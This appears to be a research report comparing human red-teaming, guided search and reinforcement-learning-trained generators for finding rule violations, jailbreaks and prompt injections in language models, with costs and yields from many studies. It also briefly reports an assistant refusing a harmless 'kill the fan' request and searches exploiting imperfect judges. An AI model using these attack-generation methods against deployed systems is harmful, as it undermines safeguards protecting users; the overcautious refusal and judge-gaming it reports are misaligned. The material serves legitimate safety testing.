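Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that faces prejudice in hiring and dating. Each participant received $38 for the session and spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express that prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, which works out at about 17 minutes and $14.60 per success. Each attempt was a whole conversation, averaging 6.7 turns, so each success took roughly 11 messages.

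| Study | Attempts | Attempts per success | Time per success | Pay per success | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 38,961 | 2.9 | at most 17 minutes | $4.30–$5.40 | the tester |
| Ziegler and colleagues, no tool | unknown | unknown | 20 minutes, then 44 | unknown | other people |
| Sun and colleagues | 8,881 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Sharma and colleagues | unknown | no success | none in 4,720 hours | no success | a model, using a scoring guide |
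| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 | 31 | unknown | $4.63 in prizes | a program and a model |
| Kim and colleagues | 82 | 1.6 | 17 minutes | $14.60 | the tester |

We can't rank the methods by these figures, because getting a rude remark from a 2022 model is a very different achievement from landing a concealed attack on a 2025 agent. The two studies with the fewest attempts per success are also the only two in which testers judged their own attempts. Such judgments may be unreliable. Redwood's contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed described an injury, yet people labelled just 46% of the first round's passages as injurious.

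As a rough comparison, an attempt by one of Anthropic's crowdworkers cost 75 to 95 times as much as one of the shop's 2-cent messages. Ignoring the cost of checking results, people find violations more cheaply only if their success rate is at least 75 to 95 times the generator's yield. They would have to succeed in 38% to 48% of attempts if that yield is 0.5%, but in only about 8% to 10% if it is 0.1%. People become better value as unguided yields fall, unless their own success rate falls just as fast.

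### Why the bill grows

A developer can't buy a set of human prompts once and keep using it. When OpenAI reran the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, which it had trained to resist prompt injection, none worked, and the one apparent success was a grading error. Gray Swan has had to keep collecting new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

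Old prompts still work on some models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A prompt that took 200 attempts to find may therefore be more useful than one that took 12. But the old collection helps least when a developer upgrades to a stronger model and needs new prompts.

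More rules, languages and model changes multiply the work. If the shop grew and its assistant had 20 rules, worked in 5 languages and changed to a new model 4 times a year, there would be 400 combinations of rule, language and model. Finding ten violations for each would mean finding 4,000 a year, which would cost about $58,000 at the rate in the Korean study and take about 2,900 hours at Redwood's 44 minutes each. Translating and reusing prompts would reduce the work, but training the assistant on the violations would make the next ones slower to find.

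Writing test prompts can distress the people who do it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, distress rose sharply during the task, and five of the 20 Korean participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The researchers had already screened out seven applicants at risk of trauma. They also added a rest break and a debriefing, so a session with 45 minutes of testing lasted two hours or more. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly enjoyed their task. They could choose their own topics, whereas Kim's participants had to provoke insults about themselves.

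### What people still do better

That personal connection also made their prompts good. One participant, a private tutor, based a scenario on what older colleagues had said about parents who want tutors only from prestigious universities. A developer might not have thought to ask a generator for that situation. However, the study didn't compare the participants' prompts with ones written by outsiders or models, so it can't show how much the experience added.

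*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written prompts. Each prompt had to be a message from someone who can't use the help a chatbot would normally suggest, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. The message had to sound natural and never state the obstacle, but include enough clues for someone from the region to work it out.

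The researchers tried to generate these messages with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, using multi-step pipelines, adversarial generation and example prompts, but none of the set-ups worked well enough. Some messages named the obstacle outright, some hid it so thoroughly that a local reader couldn't have found it, and some described the situation as a Western observer would. In one scenario, a doctoral student in the US might not be able to return after a parent's burial because of a travel ban. The human-written message is about choosing between saying goodbye and finishing the degree. In the model-written one, the student asks about emergency exceptions and humanitarian visas, though the researchers thought someone in that position would already know these were hopeless.

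The researchers therefore wrote 441 messages by hand and kept 400. As a check, 57 people from 37 countries read a sample of 200, each seeing only messages set in their own region. These readers correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of the messages. The researchers don't report hours or pay, so the cost per message is unknown.

Iranmanesh and colleagues judged the quality of the model-written messages. They don't report how many failed, or compare how often model-written and hand-written messages drew bad advice, so unnatural messages might draw just as many violations. Generators newer than the two they tried may also write better messages. The hand-written set does expose weaknesses in recent models. A model judge gave GPT-6.1 Sol 4.41 out of 5 for understanding the person's situation but only 3.08 for the safety of its advice.

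People may also be better at coming up with entirely new scenarios and kinds of attack. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in more of the competition's scenarios than people had, but people had already designed those scenarios and chosen the harmful actions. OpenAI cautions that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the automated attacker would miss.

A developer can also use a model to produce variations on what people have written. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase their contractors' passages and kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This produced 12,514 paraphrases from a training set of 1,492 hand-written passages. People labelled only 21% of the paraphrases as injurious, compared with 46% of the originals, but the paraphrases still contained about 2,600 failures, against roughly 690 in the originals. People had to read all 12,514 paraphrases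 to find these failures.

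## Does guided search find more violations than random sampling on the same budget?

A guided search program can adjust its prompts to the target's replies, as human testers do, by learning which kinds of prompt to ask the generator for, without retraining the generator. In most published comparisons, guided search finds more violations than random sampling in the same time or with the same number of calls, often two to four times as many. The gain varies a lot between targets, and the extra violations tend to resemble one another.

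Guided search raises the share, *q*, of the kinds of prompt whose violation rate, *v*, seems high. It doesn't change *v* for any kind.

### One request through STELLAR

STELLAR, which Sorokin and colleagues tried on BMW's navigation assistant, searches over descriptions of prompts, and a language model writes a prompt from each description. Each description specifies the request's content (such as venue type, cuisine and minimum rating), its style (such as politeness or slang) and any errors (such as missing words or an "uh").

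The program starts with 20 random descriptions. Suppose one describes a polite, error-free request for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4. Rules first remove features that don't belong together, such as a cuisine for a hospital. GPT-4o-mini then turns the description into a request of at most 12 words, and the assistant answers it.

Suppose a customer asks for Italian food and the assistant suggests a Chinese restaurant rated 3.5. The program compares the suggestion with the request feature by feature, counting the type of venue double. The suggestion gets 2 points out of 2 for being a restaurant, 0 out of 1 for cuisine and about 0.75 out of 1 for a rating one step too low. The total is 2.75 out of 4, or about 0.69, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so the test counts as a violation. A Chinese restaurant rated 4 would score 0.75 and pass, even though the cuisine is wrong.

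A model judge also scores the spoken reply, weighting relevance at 0.55, directness at 0.3 and offering a next step at 0.15. A relevant but slightly wordy reply that offers no next step scores 0.70, so the test fails even if the choice of restaurant is perfect. Some of the violations in these studies may be this mild.

The program uses the scores to choose which descriptions to reuse. It draws small groups at random and takes the worst-scoring description from each as a parent. Crossover then swaps features between two parents. For example, if the parents are an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5, swapping the cuisines gives a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Mutation changes features at random, and might turn the Italian restaurant into a French bakery.

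GPT-4o-mini writes requests for the new descriptions, the assistant answers them, and the program keeps 20 of the worst-scoring descriptions for the next round. Because there are two scores, one description ranks ahead of another if it scores at least as badly on both and worse on one. The program also discards requests that are nearly identical to others. A two-hour run allows about 900 tests, or roughly 45 rounds of 20.

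If slang makes the assistant lose track of the cuisine, descriptions with slang will score badly, so the search will keep them and reuse the slang in new descriptions. Nobody has to guess in advance that slang matters, as long as someone included it in the list of features.

### Results on five systems

In the first study, from January 2026, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many violations as the unguided methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. In September, Sorokin and colleagues published a larger comparison with newer models. It covers five systems: standalone language models that should refuse harmful requests, two navigation assistants, and two assistants that control car functions such as windows and seat heating. Each pair has one open-source assistant and one from BMW. The researchers tested these systems with eight models, in 18 configurations altogether. They ran each method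 six times for two hours per run and averaged the results.

| System | Model | Random sampling | STELLAR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 91 | 4.3 |
| Safety | GPT-OSS-120B | 21 | 155 | 7.5 |
| Safety | DeepSeek-V2-16B | 198 | 412 | 2.1 |
| Open-source navigation | GPT-5 | 56 | 209 | 3.7 |
| BMW navigation | GPT-5 | 123 | 191 | 1.6 |
| Open-source car control | GPT-5 | 40 | 133 | 3.3 |

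Across all 15 configurations of the first four systems, STELLAR found between 1.5 and 7.5 times as many violations as random sampling, with a median of 2.8. For GPT-5 on open-source navigation, at about 900 tests per run, the yield rose from about 6% with random sampling to about 23% with STELLAR. The violation counts are means per run and exclude near-duplicates.

The results of guided search vary widely between runs. On GPT-OSS-120B, it found an average of 155 violations with a standard deviation of 65, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 for random sampling. A developer who can do only one two-hour run should expect a less predictable result from guided search, although even a poor run would probably find more violations than random sampling on this model.

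Random sampling is also a weak baseline in some of these tests. On open-source car control, it found 16 violations with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 19 with GPT-4o. The combinatorial method, which covers all combinations of any four features and uses no feedback, found 46 and 61. STELLAR found 56 and 82, about 1.2 to 1.3 times as many as the combinatorial method. On these two models, the combinatorial method beat both of the later, diversified versions of STELLAR.

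BMW's own car-control assistant is the main exception to the general result. For this assistant, Sorokin and colleagues report a significant gain from guidance with GPT-4o but none with GPT-5 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large open model. With GPT-5, random sampling found 32 violations and the combinatorial method 36, while the two diversified searches found 31 and 29.

The researchers don't explain this, but guidance can help only if *v* differs between kinds of prompt. Suppose two assistants each break a rule in 5% of random tests. If the first fails 5% of the time on every kind of request, it makes no difference which kind a search favours. If the second fails half the time on a tenth of the kinds and never on the rest, a search that found those kinds could raise the yield to 50%. BMW's car-control assistant may be closer to the first. With GPT-5, its most common fault was carrying out only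 part of a request, which could happen with almost any combination of windows, lights and heating. The number of combinations (about 1.9 billion) can't be the whole explanation, because guidance helped with the open-source assistant, which had the same features.

The September paper's text and tables also disagree in places. The text lists GPT-5-Chat among the models in the safety test, but the results table has DeepSeek-V2-16B. The text reports no relevant difference on safety between STELLAR and its diversified versions, but in the table STELLAR has 412 violations for one model, against 230 and 251 for the diversified versions, and 155 for another, against 44 and 39. The text says all three guided versions beat the unguided methods on BMW's car control with GPT-4o, but the table has 278 violations for one of them and 281 for random sampling. The paper also mentions over a million tests.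 The table implies 576 runs, which would take exactly the reported 48 days at two hours each, but at 900 tests per run that is only about 520,000 tests. None of these discrepancies affects the large gap between STELLAR and random sampling, which appears in both the text and the table.

### Searching against an imperfect judge

GPT-4o-mini judged these violations, and nobody checked all of them by hand. Its F1 score was 0.79 for safety, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car control. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that are correct with the share of violations it catches, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.79 means that 21% of the flags are wrong.

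If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies, about 18 of the 21 violations that random sampling found in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be false alarms. The ratio of 4.3 would then be very weak evidence about real violations.

A search can amplify the judge's mistakes, because it produces more of whatever the judge scores badly. If the judge marks down a harmless kind of reply, the search will keep the prompts that draw this reply and generate more like them. This has happened in a neighbouring field, where models evolve programs to solve a task. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reran the programs that such searches had produced and found that a fivefold improvement on one task disappeared, because the search had favoured programs that exploited the scoring.

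Two human checks suggest that guided search finds real faults. A BMW specialist with seven years' experience of conversational assistants reviewed groups of violations from the car-control assistant with GPT-5, reading 20 tests from each group. The groups reduced to six types, all of which the specialist judged realistic. In one, the assistant refused a harmless request to "kill the fan", probably because it took the slang as malicious.

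*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) provides the other check, using a simpler search. The search started from a single question, which a model rephrased in several ways. Each version was sent to the target, and the one that drew the most toxic reply, according to an automatic classifier, became the starting point for the next round. Psychologists and psychotherapists rated the resulting replies as significantly more toxic than those from random search and other baselines. But the study measured how toxic the replies became, not how many violations the search would find on a fixed budget.

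The type of violation also matters. The January study sorted the faults in BMW's navigation assistant into nine types, and STELLAR found 91% of the cases in which the call to the assistant failed. These failures affect drivers, but they may have more to do with the server than with the prompt. The expert said that earlier testing had missed two of the nine types. STELLAR found 83% of the violations of one of these types and 60% of the other, but these high shares partly reflect that it found far more violations overall than the other two methods.

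### More violations, fewer kinds

To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped all violations into clusters with similar requests and replies. They drew a sample of the same size from each method's violations and counted the clusters it covered. The table shows the averages for the safety test across its six models.

| Method | Mean violations per run | Share of clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
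| Random sampling | 77 | 65% |
| Combinatorial sampling | 83 | 61% |
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% |

STELLAR found more than twice as many violations as random sampling, but in samples of equal size, the violations it found covered fewer kinds. This is because once a description leads to a violation, the search keeps producing similar descriptions.

The diversified versions counteract this loss of variety. STELLAR-D keeps an archive of requests that led to violations and favors new requests that are unlike them. It also regularly replaces some of the tests that aren't producing violations with new random descriptions. STELLAR-DS draws several random descriptions for each replacement and uses the one least like the archive. On safety, both versions recovered part of the lost variety but found little more than half as many violations as STELLAR.

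In the navigation tests, samples from STELLAR-DS reached 86% of the clusters with the open-source assistant, compared with 82% for random sampling and 75% for STELLAR. With GPT-5, STELLAR-DS found about twice as many violations as random sampling (116 against 56). For a developer who wants to find many varied violations in a similar system, STELLAR-DS is probably the best choice.

Comparing equal samples is fair in one respect, but it doesn't show how many kinds of violation each method found in total. For GPT-OSS-120B, random sampling found about 21 violations per run and STELLAR found 155, so the comparison used at most about 21 of STELLAR's. That sample reached 25% of the clusters, against 54% for random sampling. A developer would keep all 155, but the study doesn't report whether together they reached more clusters than random sampling did, or fewer.

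In January, the researchers hadn't described any such correction for the number of violations, and STELLAR looked better. On GPT-5-Chat it reached 98% of the clusters, compared with 96% for random sampling. That comparison favoured STELLAR, because a method that finds more violations has more chances to hit each cluster. Random sampling still reached more clusters on four of the six models in the safety test and tied on another.

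### Picking prompts from a fixed pool

A search can also choose among prompts that already exist. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) started with pools of up to a million prompts and allowed 20,000 calls to the target, the older chatbot BlenderBot-3B.

The program first tests some random prompts. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how offensive the reply to each untested prompt will be and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Prompts with similar meanings get similar predictions. The program picks the next prompts by their expected improvement, E[max(*f*(*u*) − *f*⁺, 0)], where *f*(*u*) is the offensiveness of the reply to prompt *u* and *f*⁺ is a reference level based on the results so far. A prompt can therefore rank highly because its predicted offensiveness is high or because the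 prediction is uncertain. The program also subtracts a penalty for prompts that share many phrases with violating prompts it has already found.

Guided search raised the share of violations from 0.8% to 10.3% in a pool of inputs written by the language model Bloom. Those figures count all 20,000 calls and rely on an automatic judge. In a pool of human attempts to provoke chatbots, the share rose from 25.2% to 50.2%. The violating inputs were also slightly more varied than those from random sampling, at least in wording.

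The most useful result for a developer today may be a simpler baseline. Lee and colleagues ranked the prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves were and sent the target the top 20,000, without using any of its replies. This yielded 7.8% on the Bloom pool and 57.2% on the human one. On another model-written pool it yielded 41.5%, compared with 11.4% for the search when it didn't use the prompts' offensiveness and 52.5% when it did.

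So a simple filter can sometimes produce much of the apparent gain from feedback, but it can also do worse than random sampling. When GPT-3 had to continue a text, the most offensive openings led to toxic continuations in 24.0% of cases, compared with 34.1% for random openings and 50.6% for those found by the search. Ranking by offensiveness would probably work badly on current models too, since they have learned to refuse openly offensive prompts. A developer can still look for a different filter. The shop, for example, could first send the messages that mention money and an earlier promise, then see how many more violations a search finds.

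A pool also limits what a search can find, so Lee and colleagues tried a version of the search that could replace a few words in each prompt it selected. On the Bloom pool, the yield rose to 39.1%.

### Learning which ingredients to combine

Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One applied a similar idea to a much larger set of possibilities in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). They used a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for disguising them. An existing method, WildTeaming, picks a request and one or more tactics at random and has a model write a prompt from them. The researchers replaced the random choice with a learned one.

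In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. A small neural network with about 2,200 parameters predicts how likely each combination is to succeed, based on the meaning of the request and the tactic. The program then draws a score for each from a normal distribution whose mean is the prediction and whose spread reflects the network's uncertainty, and uses the combination with the highest score. This method, called Thompson sampling, mostly picks combinations that are likely to succeed but still tries uncertain ones. Mixtral, which is not trained during the search, writes the prompt, the target model answers it, and a classifier, Llama Guard 2, decides whether the answer is unsafe. The program then trains the network on the result. It never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so it has to find similar ones.

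The search ran for 10,000 trials in each of two settings, a cautious one that explores more and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked. The yields cover all trials, including the early ones in which the network had learned little.

| Target | Random combination | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
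| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the success rate on all three models, but this is true only of the aggressive setting. The cautious setting raised the rate by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

The cautious setting may still be the better choice. On Llama-3-70B, random combination produced 876 successes from 864 different harmful requests. The cautious setting produced 1,552 successes from 1,321 requests, and its successes were on average about as similar to one another as those from random combination. The aggressive setting produced about five times as many successes as random combination (4,500), but they were more alike and came from only about 20% more requests (1,052). It did use many more tactics than random combination (2,933 against 876), which would be useful to a developer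 who wants to know how people might disguise a request.

Some of what the network learned applied to other models. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version drew violations from Llama-3-70B in 25.4% of trials without further training. This was nearly three times the rate for random combination, though well below the 45.0% it reached when trained on Llama-3-70B itself. A developer could train the network on a cheap model first and then make fewer calls to an expensive one.

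Zymet and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 93.4% on Llama-3-70B for HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. For the 93.4% figure, a request counts as a success if any of up to 150 tries works. If every try were equally likely to succeed, a 1.8% chance per try would be enough to reach that rate. The comparison leaves out random combination, which succeeded in 8.8% of its trials on this model. Those trials used different requests and a different judge, but random combination might well have scored highly on HarmBench too. The network had also learned from 10,000 trials before the test began, and the figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper.

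### What counts as the same budget

The main comparison by Zymet and colleagues is much better controlled than the one on HarmBench, because both methods had 10,000 trials and took about the same time. Each run used 70 to 120 hours of graphics-processor time, nearly all of it for the language models. On Llama-3-70B, that is about 7 minutes per success for random combination and 1.5 minutes for the aggressive setting.

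Guidance can add more overhead than that. The toxicity search by Corbo and colleagues increased running time by 22% to 35% on average. A method with that overhead runs 18% to 26% fewer tests in a fixed time, so it has to find more violations per test to match random sampling's total. Sorokin and colleagues' comparison accounts for this overhead because its two-hour limit includes the time for writing and judging prompts.

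When a developer pays by the token, the unit of text that model providers charge for, neither time nor the number of calls captures the whole cost. If a search shows the generator long examples of earlier successes, the developer pays for those examples again with every new prompt. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* therefore compares guided and independent sampling at equal token cost. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies how to order a fixed set of attacks, similarly counts the cost of choosing an attack as well as the cost of carrying it out.

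These budgets leave out the work people do before a search starts. For the in-car tests, Sorokin and colleagues interviewed BMW's experts about how drivers phrase requests, collected 300 ratings of example replies to set the weights for navigation, and ran trial searches to choose the settings. Random sampling also needs the list of features and the judge, but the judge only has to give a yes-or-no verdict, and there are no settings to tune. For a single test of a weak assistant, random sampling may be enough. The extra preparation makes more sense for a company that will rerun the search each time it changes the model.

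## What changes when the prompt generator is trained on its own successes?

A guided search changes what developers ask a generator to write, but not the generator itself. Developers can also train the generator, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what a model writes) so that it writes more prompts like the ones that have worked. In the founding experiment, training raised the yield more than tenfold, largely because the generator wrote prompts about the same thing over and over. Training also needs some successful prompts to begin with, and an untrained generator may not find any against the strongest current models.

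### Four ways to question one chatbot

Perez and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022. Their target was a chatbot that DeepMind had made by putting a human-written text before each conversation with Gopher, its language model with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot had none of the safety training that current chatbots get. Gopher also generated the test prompts. To judge the replies, the researchers trained a much smaller version of Gopher on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. This judge estimated the probability, *r*, that each reply was offensive, and a reply counted as a violation if *r* was at least 0.5.

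In the first method, zero-shot sampling, the generator got no examples. The researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list. This produced the 500,000 questions mentioned earlier, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

The second method, few-shot sampling, put five of those questions into the list as examples. The researchers picked each with a probability proportional to e^(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the score of the question's reply. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. This doubled the yield to 7.7% without changing the generator's weights.

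For the third method, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the generator to imitate 90% of the 18,444 questions that had worked, and kept the rest to check progress. They stopped after one pass through the data so that the generator would still produce somewhat varied questions. The yield was 8.7%, almost the same as with few-shot sampling.

### How the reinforcement learning worked

Fine-tuning only trains the generator to imitate old questions. In reinforcement learning, the fourth method, the generator writes new questions during training and receives a score, called a reward, for each one. The training algorithm then makes the generator more likely to write questions that earned a higher reward than expected, and less likely to write the others. Perez and colleagues started from the fine-tuned generator and used the reward −ln(1 − *r*).

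| Judge's probability that the reply is offensive (*r*) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 |

The reward rises faster as *r* approaches 1. Suppose one question always draws a borderline reply with *r* = 0.5, while another draws replies with *r* = 0.1 half the time and *r* = 0.9 the other half. The average *r* is the same, but the average reward is 0.69 for the first question and 1.20 for the second. Training therefore favours questions that sometimes draw a blatantly offensive reply.

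With this reward alone, the generator could keep writing its single best question. The researchers therefore added a penalty for diverging from the starting model. For each next word, the penalty is the sum of π(*w*) × log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) over all possible words *w*, where π(*w*) is the probability that the generator in training assigns to *w* and π₀(*w*) is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

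In an invented example, the starting model gives the word "invisible" a 1% chance at some point in a question. If training raises that to 10% and scales down all the other words equally, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10 + 0.9 × log(0.90/0.99), or about 0.14. If training raises it to 50%, the penalty is about 1.61. The penalty is therefore small when training slightly favors a useful word, but grows quickly as the preference gets stronger. Its effect on training depends on a weight, α, which the researchers set to 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30. The reward got the remaining weight, 1 − α.

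### What the trained generator wrote

The table compares the methods with 2,598 questions from an existing data set, written by people who were paid to provoke chatbots. The last column measures repeated wording by comparing each question with its closest match in a sample of 1,000. A score of 100 would mean the two are identical.

| Source of the questions | Yield according to the judge | Questions that were offensive themselves | Repeated wording |
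|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42 |
| Few-shot sampling | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 52 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 49 |

When trained by reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty, the generator drew offensive replies with more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". These asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and the chatbot tended to answer with things like spying on people. Even if every question without the word drew an offensive reply, nearly half of the offensive replies would still come from questions about invisibility.

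The zero-shot questions had already exposed this weakness. When Perez and colleagues sorted the violating ones into 100 groups by wording, one group included a question about becoming invisible. Training raised the share, *q*, of a kind of question with a high violation rate, *v*, as a guided search does. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to a reward that counts only success. Later methods try to prevent it by rewarding variety as well.

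Lowering the penalty strength α from 0.40 to 0.35 doubled the yield but also raised the repetition score from 52 to 79. At 0.40, the generator's questions were about as varied as the human ones and drew slightly more violations.

That doesn't show that the generator was better than people at this. The people had written their questions for other chatbots and never saw this one's replies. The comparison also used only their opening questions, although they had whole conversations to provoke an offensive reply. The generated and human questions also differed in content. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply from the Gopher chatbot, 37 never appear in the human data set.

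Few-shot sampling did surprisingly well with a smaller generator, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher. The yield rose from 4.3% zero-shot to 13.4% when the researchers picked the examples almost entirely from the highest-scoring questions. That was close to the yield from reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty, and the questions became hardly more repetitive. But 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, and current models have learned to refuse such prompts.

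All these yields are based on the judge's labels, and nobody confirmed the violations by hand. The judge's accuracy on the human data set was about 84.5%. One of the replies it flagged with the highest confidence said the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby, which many people wouldn't count as a violation.

### Why unguided sampling came first

Of the four methods in the table, the later ones all built on the zero-shot questions, so unguided sampling and training are better understood as two stages of one procedure than as alternatives.

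The 42.3% figure leaves out the 500,000 calls that supplied the first successes and the calls made during training. If the developer sends only 2,598 questions from the trained generator, the yield over both stages is about 3.9%, hardly more than zero-shot sampling alone. With 500,000 questions from the trained generator, it would be about 23%. Neither yield counts the training calls. Training is worthwhile when the developer will use the generator heavily, or when a much smaller first sample would have been enough.

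The first stage is also useful by itself. Perez and colleagues studied the varied zero-shot violations to understand why the chatbot failed. They also checked the replies to the same 500,000 questions for copying of at least 13 consecutive words from the training data, and found 1,709 cases. A set made up mostly of questions about invisibility would probably have been much less useful for that.

Changing the generator's instructions helped too. When the researchers asked it for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained a phone number. Some were real helplines or personal numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own. When they asked for questions about home addresses, only one reply contained an address, and it appeared to be made up.

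The online shop's five violations would make a poor training set because four of them have the same cause. A generator trained on them would mostly write messages that the developer could get by asking for them directly. A larger unguided sample would make a better training set if it contained more kinds of violation.

### Training on one set of goals and testing on another

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to write prompts for a list of goals, such as getting the target model to produce malware. The reward was 1 for a prompt that succeeded, 0 for a well-formatted prompt that failed, and −0.2 for badly formatted output. The final tests targeted Qwen3-8B itself and Gemma-3-12B, another small downloadable model.

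On goals seen in training, 85% of the trained generator's prompts succeeded, compared with 33.9% for the same model without training. On new goals, the trained model's success rate was 29.4% and the untrained model's was 20.9%. A second trained version reached 37.8% on new goals, but the validation test, which used only familiar goals, ranked it below the first, so a developer relying on that test would have picked the version that did worse on new goals.

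Part of the difference between familiar and new goals may arise because a language model judged success on the familiar goals, while simple detection programs judged it on the new ones. But the success rate on some new goals peaked early and then fell as training continued, which suggests that the generator was specialising in the goals it was trained on. A generator trained to find refund promises may not be as good at finding leaked PINs.

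The untrained generator in this study succeeded with a third of its prompts, so training had plenty of successes to learn from. Such a high starting rate is becoming less common. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) note in *WeirdChat* that surprising and harmful behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved.

### When the first yield is close to zero

Many current training methods have the generator write a group of prompts for the same goal and compare their rewards. Each prompt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of 12 prompts succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the successful prompt scores about 3.3 and the others about −0.3, so training makes the successful one more likely. If all 12 fail, every score is zero and the generator learns nothing from that group.

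A group is therefore useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*, where *s* is the chance that a single prompt succeeds and *K* is the group size. The table shows this probability for groups of 12, assuming every goal is equally hard.

| Chance that one prompt succeeds | Share of groups that are useful |
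|---|---|
| 34% | 99% |
| 3.7% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 6% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% |

At a success rate of 0.001%, a developer would need on average more than 8,000 groups, or about 100,000 calls, to get one useful group. *Auto-RT* (2025) warns that when the reward for violations gives no guidance, training shifts towards the other terms in the reward. With a reward like the one Padmakumar and colleagues used, a generator that never succeeded could still learn to format its output neatly.

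Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small generator, Qwen3-4B, to write prompt injections against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and the more robust Terra. When they trained the generator directly against either model, it never succeeded in the final test. They then trained it on easier targets before harder ones. They report the success rate for single attempts and the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

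| Targets used in training, in order | Final target | Single attempts | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Starting with an easy target wasn't enough on its own. The generator learned to succeed against GPT-4o-mini, but what it learned almost never worked on Luna, so it again had almost no successes to train on. GPT-5-nano was a much better first target for reaching Luna, but not for reaching Terra.

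Before the final stage of training against Terra, the researchers measured how often each generator already succeeded. The generator trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts. By the earlier rule of thumb, its success rate was probably below 0.17%, though not necessarily zero. The generator also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. Those successes came from only about 11 of the 180 tasks, but they were enough for training to reach a 45.0% success rate within ten tries. A developer can run the same check before starting a round of training.

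The drift penalty can be a hindrance in this situation, because it holds the generator close to a starting model that doesn't succeed. Yin and colleagues used a training method that replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied wording, which grows when successes are rare. It also gives rare successes extra weight. Neither feature produced a success against Luna or Terra without the easier targets. (OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets improve together.)

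Graded scores, which some guided searches use, can also help in training. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, test safety filters for financial services at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it complies with the rules, and only a score below 0.25 counts as a violation. If 11 replies are flat refusals and one engages with part of the request, that one earns a higher reward even though it breaks no rule. If a filter can block prompts before they reach the model, a prompt that gets through can also earn partial credit.

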